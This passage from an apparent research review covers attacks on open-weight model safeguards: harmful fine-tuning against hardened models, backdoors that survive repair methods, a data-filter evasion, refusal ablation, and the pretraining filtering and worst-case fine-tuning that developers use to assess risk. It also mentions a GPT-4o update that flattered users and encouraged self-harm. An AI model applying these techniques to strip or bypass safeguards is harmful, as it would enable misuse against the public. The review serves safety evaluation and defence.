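Zloczower and colleagues made the attack longer but no more sophisticated. They hardened four models with six methods (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD). They then fine-tuned each hardened model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. This gave 72 runs, plus 12 on undefended models for comparison.

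They measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points in every run. The harmfulness score was the average StrongREJECT rating on 1,000 harmful prompts outside the training data. The capability score was the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, with 600 questions in total.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520 and averaged 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, hardening had made almost no difference after three epochs. The six hardened models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

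In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, after about as much training as in the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues' conclusion that most of the defences delay an attack may therefore overstate their effect.

Harmfulness increased, but not every attack produced a useful harmful model. The table shows four contrasting cases at the highest learning rate.

| | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
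|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | not reported | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | at most 0.069 | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine succeeded completely, and the model became more capable. CTRAP is meant to make harmful training ruin the model, but the model lost only about an eighth of its capability score. VAA was a more successful defence on Qwen3, where harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell, while capability dropped to about the level of guessing. An attacker would gain little from the final model, but could stop training earlier and keep a better one.

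VAA on Zephyr is the clearest success for a defence in this study. The model's harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate or measuring point. VAA trains refusals under small changes to the weights and puts extra emphasis on the safety examples that the model tends to forget during fine-tuning. However, before any attack, VAA had already removed more than a third of the model's capability, compared with the undefended model's score of 0.664. Few developers would accept that loss in a model for general use. The attack used only one dataset and one random seed, so other researchers would need to attack this model in different ways before anyone could call it durable.

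The whole study has several limits. The attacker saw the same 9,000 examples in the same order, and each combination of model, defence and learning rate had only one run. The smallest increases could therefore be due to chance, although chance could hardly explain an increase in every run. The researchers also had to adapt SAM-unlearning, which was originally designed to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. They did not test RepNoise or the other method that tries to remove harmful information.

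### Attacks at another stage

Designers usually test a defence against attacks on the fine-tuning stage it protects. Li and colleagues tested defences against attacks on other stages, using models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

In one set of tests, the researchers tried to repair a model that an attacker had backdoored through fine-tuning. They tested Antidote, which deletes weights, and Safe LoRA, which projects the LoRA update onto a safety direction. The table shows the attack success rate on 50 harmful prompts with the trigger, before and after each repair.

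| | Antidote | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 94% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3B | 64% → 98% | 74% → 62% |
| Llama 3B Instruct | 84% → 44% | 80% → 70% |
| Qwen 4B | 70% → 70% | 62% → 36% |
| Qwen 4B Instruct | 4% → 6% | 8% → 0% |

Antidote helped one model substantially but seriously damaged another. On Llama 3B, which had no safety training of its own, compliance without the trigger rose from 4% to 88%. Antidote probably deleted weights that the model needed for its normal behaviour. Safe LoRA was more consistent but usually left the backdoor working.

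Safe LoRA did worse against a malicious LoRA adapter that an attacker publishes for others to install. It lowered the attack success rate by at most about 4 percentage points, leaving it above 86%. The attacker had placed the backdoor in one type of layer, and Li and colleagues suggest that Safe LoRA's safety direction mostly reflects another type.

They also hardened three models with Vaccine, RepNoise or backdoor-enhanced alignment, then inserted a trigger that made the models misjudge the sentiment of a text. The trigger worked at least 98% of the time on every model. This result refutes little, because the designers of these defences wanted to preserve refusals and never claimed to stop a backdoor in a sentiment classifier. But it shows that a developer can't assume a model hardened against one kind of tampering will resist another. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that some models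 hardened against fine-tuning also fail under tampering that involves no training.

### Few adaptive tests of filters and penalties

Researchers have mostly run these adversarial tests on hardened models. They have tested providers' filters and penalties much less, perhaps because outsiders can download a hardened model but cannot inspect a commercial fine-tuning service. The attacks on OpenAI's service showed that checks on individual examples can fail. But for most published filters and penalties, nobody outside the original team seems to have designed an attack specifically for that method.

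Designers have run few adaptive tests, and these tend to try only one or two evasions. GradShield's designers, for example, began every harmful answer with the same first word as a refusal. *MetaDefense* (2025) describes a defence that checks for harm before the model answers and again during the answer. Its designers tested it against an attacker who fills the training data with false assurances that the content is harmless. The attack success rate on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct stayed at or below 0.2%, and accuracy on the ordinary tasks hardly changed. The defence did well against this obvious trick, but an attacker who studied the method might think of a better one.

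Li and colleagues tested two penalty methods independently, though with standard attacks. In the first test, they added harmful examples to the training data for a sentiment task, one for every ten ordinary examples. Lisa lowered the share of harmful answers only from 89.0% to 78.5% on Llama 3B Instruct and from 90.0% to 77.5% on Qwen 4B Instruct, with no loss of accuracy on the task. These figures are not directly comparable with those from Lisa's designers, who used larger models and different training.

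SaLoRA, a projection method, was effective when the fine-tuning data was harmless, and both models then refused 99% of harmful requests. When 250 harmful examples were added to 5,000 ordinary ones, it reduced the attack success rate only from 96% to 84% on the Llama model and from 94% to 88% on the Qwen model. The method seems better at preventing accidents than at stopping attacks, even when the attacker does not try to get around it.

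Li and colleagues provide indirect evidence that an attack could get past a data filter. They repeated a two-stage attack that trains a model on only ten harmless questions and answers. The share of harmful requests that the model refused fell from 74% to 6% on Llama 3B Instruct and from 100% to 22% on Qwen 4B Instruct. They did not run a filter on the training data, but the data contained no harmful content for a filter to detect.

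### How much safety scores vary between runs

Small differences between defences may mean very little, because repeating the same fine-tuning job with a different random seed can change how many unsafe requests the model fulfils. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation in 150 fine-tuned versions of two open models. The study repeated each fine-tuning job with five random seeds, using only harmless training data, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests the resulting models fulfilled.

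In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, after four epochs on the same data. Part of the variation came from randomness in generating text during the test. This effect was generally larger after fine-tuning than before.

If a researcher trains one model without a defence and one with it, and they score 82% and 73%, the defence may have had no effect, because scores can vary between training runs. Several results in this field have this problem. SaLoRA's six-point improvement on the Qwen model, for example, was measured on 100 harmful requests, so chance could explain it even if training runs did not vary. In one of the PATCHER comparisons, the attack success rate was 68.2% (plus or minus 8.7 points) against Booster and 70.4% (plus or minus 1.9) against ordinary safety training.

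More runs would give a better estimate of the average, but for attacks the highest result matters more.

### What a sound test must report

Qi and colleagues recommend that designers state exactly what kind of robustness they claim, attack their own defences adaptively within those limits, and standardise their tests. The other studies suggest further requirements. A report on a defence should include:

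- **The attacks and the budget that the claim covers.** A defence against accidents in a fine-tuning service can be valuable, but its designers should not describe it as protection for released weights.
- **An attack designed for this defence.** The designers should explain how the defence works, assume that the attacker knows this, and try to remove the effect on which it depends. A search over learning rates is useful but cannot replace this step.
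- **The settings they tried and the worst result.** An average over many similar attacks can hide the one that works.
- **Harmfulness as training continues.** Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule from research on adversarial examples: double the number of attack steps and check that success does not increase. If it does, the first test was too short.
- **Several random seeds, with the range of results.** The range shows whether a difference between two methods is larger than the normal variation, and how much an attacker might gain by trying again.
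- **Capability before and after the attack.** The tests should include free-form tasks such as mathematics and code. Designers should compare the hardened model with the original as well, because a limit relative to the hardened model ignores damage that the defence has already done.
- **An undefended model under the same attack.** Without it, nobody can tell whether a low score comes from the defence or from a weak attack.
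- **More than one model.** Li and colleagues found that the same repair could help one model and harm another, depending partly on whether the model had already had safety training.

Designers should also release their code and hardened models. Qi and colleagues could find the problems in RepNoise and TAR only because both teams had done so.

None of the three large studies meets all these requirements. Qi and colleagues used several seeds and designed an attack for TAR, but studied only two defences. Hossain and colleagues searched many settings but did not design attacks for particular defences. Zloczower and colleagues tracked harmfulness and capability throughout training, but used one seed per run. Better tests could find more failures in the defences that broke, and might also break the two that held up best, VAA on Zephyr and tuned Booster against the weak attack.

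## Assurance that does not need the safeguard to survive

Outside testers have removed the refusals from most of the hardened models they attacked. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people have also fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A developer can plan for this by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that it can give little dangerous help even if it stops refusing. It can also remove the refusals itself before release and measure how dangerous the resulting model is.

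### Filtering the original training data

Models learn most of their facts during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons from the pretraining text. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". A language model had compiled the list from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training data, and about 92% of documents pass at this point.
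2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and removes those it rates as hazardous.

The blocklist takes little computation because it only matches words, and the classifier retains harmless documents that contain those words. The classifier needed less than 1% as much computation as training the language model.

The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. The "strong" filter used the blocklist alone and removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. The "weak" filter differed only in the final stage, where it added the classifier and removed 5.0% of documents.

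The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts related to dangerous ones. A model can do well without knowing much, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that never shows the model the options together and instead compares how probable the model finds each one. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the harder version.

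Filtering had little effect on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss. Their models were also weaker than other open models of similar size, so the effect of filtering on a leading model's performance is uncertain.

### Resistance to 10,000 steps of retraining

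The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains small added matrices to scramble a model's activations on hazardous text while preserving them on ordinary text. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a version that adds latent adversarial training, in which the model trains while its activations are disturbed, much as in Vaccine.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model by fine-tuning it on the hazardous biology documents for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Two runs adjusted all the weights and two used LoRA. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, and the researchers estimate that these models withstood more than ten times as much training as existing defences applied after pretraining.

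Filtering also protected well against fine-tuning that makes a model unsafe by accident. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. Harmless data can bring back compliance that safety training had suppressed, but can't easily teach a model specific facts missing from the data.

The 10,000-step figure depends on the attack, and all four runs used the same dataset and learning rate. The filtered model that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues attacked lasted only 126 steps at their highest learning rate, though practice with the question format probably helped it. A developer therefore could not promise that every attack on a filtered model would take at least 10,000 steps.

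### The cost of putting knowledge back

Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. If renting a processor costs $4 an hour, that is about $136, and an attack ten times as long would cost less than $1,400. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more.

Some researchers think good training data may be harder to get than computing power. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, even though they cover fairly harmless material. But that sum includes writing test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The data also need to be collected only once, since people can copy a dataset as easily as a model. *Open Technical Problems* says it is unclear whether data would be a serious obstacle.

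The attack also used far less text than the filter removed. If the deleted documents were of average length, the strong filter removed about 42 billion tokens from the main stage of training, and the attack used less than 1% as many. Most of the deleted text was probably harmless, so an attacker wouldn't need to replace all of it. Still, the experiment is little evidence about attackers who can train on billions of tokens. Someone who can afford to repeat pretraining on unfiltered data can always restore the knowledge.

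### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model doesn't need to have learned a fact if the user can supply it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, choosing questions that only experts could answer from memory. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well.

An attacker could therefore connect a filtered model to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the attacker could use the search tool without the model, so the model would add little. This reply is convincing when the attacker needs a single fact, but less so when the task requires finding and combining information from many papers. *Open Technical Problems* suggests that a model that lacks knowledge of a field may also be worse at searching it, as people are, but identifies no direct test of this in large models.

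Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using hazardous information in the prompt, but no model resisted an attacker who fine-tuned it first and then supplied the abstract containing that information. Filtering still limited what the models had learned, but protection against information supplied in the prompt depended on circuit breaking, which fine-tuning could remove.

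The researchers also tried training models on false information about hazardous biology, rather than only keeping them ignorant of it. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught them the field's vocabulary.

### Harms that need no special knowledge

Filtering has worked less well against abusive language and general compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, while a tendency to be abusive or obedient can develop without any particular document. A model that writes fluent letters can also write a threatening one, so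 the attacker does not need to restore any missing facts.

Filtering can also be too light to matter. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

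This was not a controlled experiment, but the result is unsurprising. If ten documents state the same fact and a developer deletes half of all documents at random, the chance of deleting all ten is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to filter out than hazardous biology because it draws on ordinary programming skills. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed hacking ability rising steadily during this training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text and exercises in the training data, and removed both for the version it planned to release.

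The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
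| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The removal raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. But it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, and the released model could still exploit most of the flaws. Moonshot had kept the general coding tasks, and the new model inherited whatever Kimi K3 had learned in pretraining. The scores don't measure how much of the lost ability an attacker could regain by fine-tuning.

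Moonshot justifies releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro mainly by comparing it with other models. According to Maier, the company does not want open models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and says that proprietary models released three or more months earlier still outperform Kimi K3.1 Pro. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by government testers, similarly placed the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, significantly below the most recent leading models. Moonshot's argument can hold even if the missing ability is easy to restore, but only if a fine-tuned version also stays behind the leading models.

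### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Wallace and colleagues tested that kind of claim directly. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, they fine-tuned the larger version to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and at least $1 million of computing power, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. At the rental price assumed above, $1 million would pay for more than 7,000 attacks of the size O'Brien and colleagues tested.

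The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. Rewarding compliance brought refusals close to zero without reducing general ability. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition exercises.

The biology results show why testing only the released model can mislead. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

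Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a proprietary OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point better than o3 on one of the four main biology tests and worse on the other three. In outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model.

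Fine-tuning hardly improved hacking ability. The gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had not refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

OpenAI used these results when deciding to release the model. They suggested that gpt-oss added little to the risk from existing open models, and the comparison probably overstated the increase because the researchers had not fine-tuned the existing models. But small additions can accumulate. If each new open model is three points more capable than the last, ten releases raise capability by 30 points, even though each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute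 risk too.

The evidence favoured release largely because gpt-oss had limited abilities. A developer whose model solves 81% of realistic hacking tasks before any malicious fine-tuning might get a much less reassuring result.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Few developers have OpenAI's resources for this kind of test. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software that carries out a simpler version. It estimates a model's effective dangerous capability as

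$$E = \text{accuracy}\times\text{compliance},$$

where accuracy is the model's score on WMDP and compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests it answers. The safety gap is the increase in E after somebody removes the safeguards.

The toolkit can remove safeguards by fine-tuning or by refusal ablation. Refusal ablation needs no training and edits the weights to suppress the internal direction most closely linked to refusal. Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it.

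At 95% compliance, those accuracies give an E of 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. At 5% compliance, the largest model's E would be only 0.04. The safety gap therefore grew with model size, as it also did for the Qwen2.5 models. Larger models can look as safe as smaller ones in an ordinary test but be more dangerous once their refusals are gone.

E is a rough measure. A model that answered every WMDP question at random and complied with 95% of requests would still score 0.24. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that compliance and accuracy are unrelated. If each is 50%, E is 0.25, but the true share of requests that get a correct answer could be anywhere from zero to 50%. Dombrowski and colleagues add that a model may be less accurate on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones in WMDP, in which case E is too high.

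Removing the safeguard by fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while removing it by refusal ablation left the quality almost unchanged. A developer who tested only fine-tuning could therefore underestimate how useful the modified model would be to an attacker.

### Why the result is an estimate

The developer tests only a few attacks, so the best result is a lower limit on what an attacker with the same budget could achieve. A stronger test raises that limit but does not show how much more an attacker could achieve.

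OpenAI's test was strong because its researchers had better training software than most attackers would have, but Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they might have underestimated the model. Their datasets were small, their tools for running it as an agent were simple, and they did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers can also use better tools and data that appear after the release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights.

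A developer could allow for this with a safety margin. Suppose a score of 60 on some test would be dangerous and the developer's best attack reaches 45. Release would be safe, as far as that test goes, if no attacker could gain another 15 points. The developer can support that assumption with evidence about how much extra data, training and better tools have helped so far. For gpt-oss, three further methods of improving its hacking added no more than four points each. This is useful evidence about those methods, but it doesn't prove that other methods would add as little.

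### Keeping the weights private

The alternatives let a developer make different claims:

| Approach | Claim it can support | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | The tested attacks restored little of the removed knowledge | More training, other data, or knowledge in the prompt |
| Worst-case fine-tuning | The developer's strongest attack produced a model below a stated level | A better attack or later tools |
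| Private weights | Outsiders can change the model only through the developer's service, and the developer can withdraw it | Theft of the weights |

Keeping the weights private gives the strongest assurance because it protects even against attacks nobody has thought of, as long as they require access to the weights. It does not prevent jailbreaks, and if the developer offers a fine-tuning service, attackers may still get past its data filters. But the developer can watch for misuse and correct mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss models, the larger of which had more than three million downloads a month when *Open Technical Problems* appeared. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the UK AI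 Security Institute's warning that the hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Private weights can also make filtering more useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep hazardous facts out of the model and store them in a separate database that only trusted users can search. Because the model can use knowledge from the prompt, which is a weakness in an open release, it could then help a vetted biologist without giving everyone else access.

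If the weights stay private, outsiders lose much of their freedom to study and adapt the model, or to run it without sending their data to a company. *Open Technical Problems* suggests a gradual release as a compromise, in which the developer might first offer fine-tuning through its own service. The developer would probably want few restrictions on the fine-tuning data at this stage, so that it could see how people would misuse the model once they had the weights. It could still decide not to publish them.
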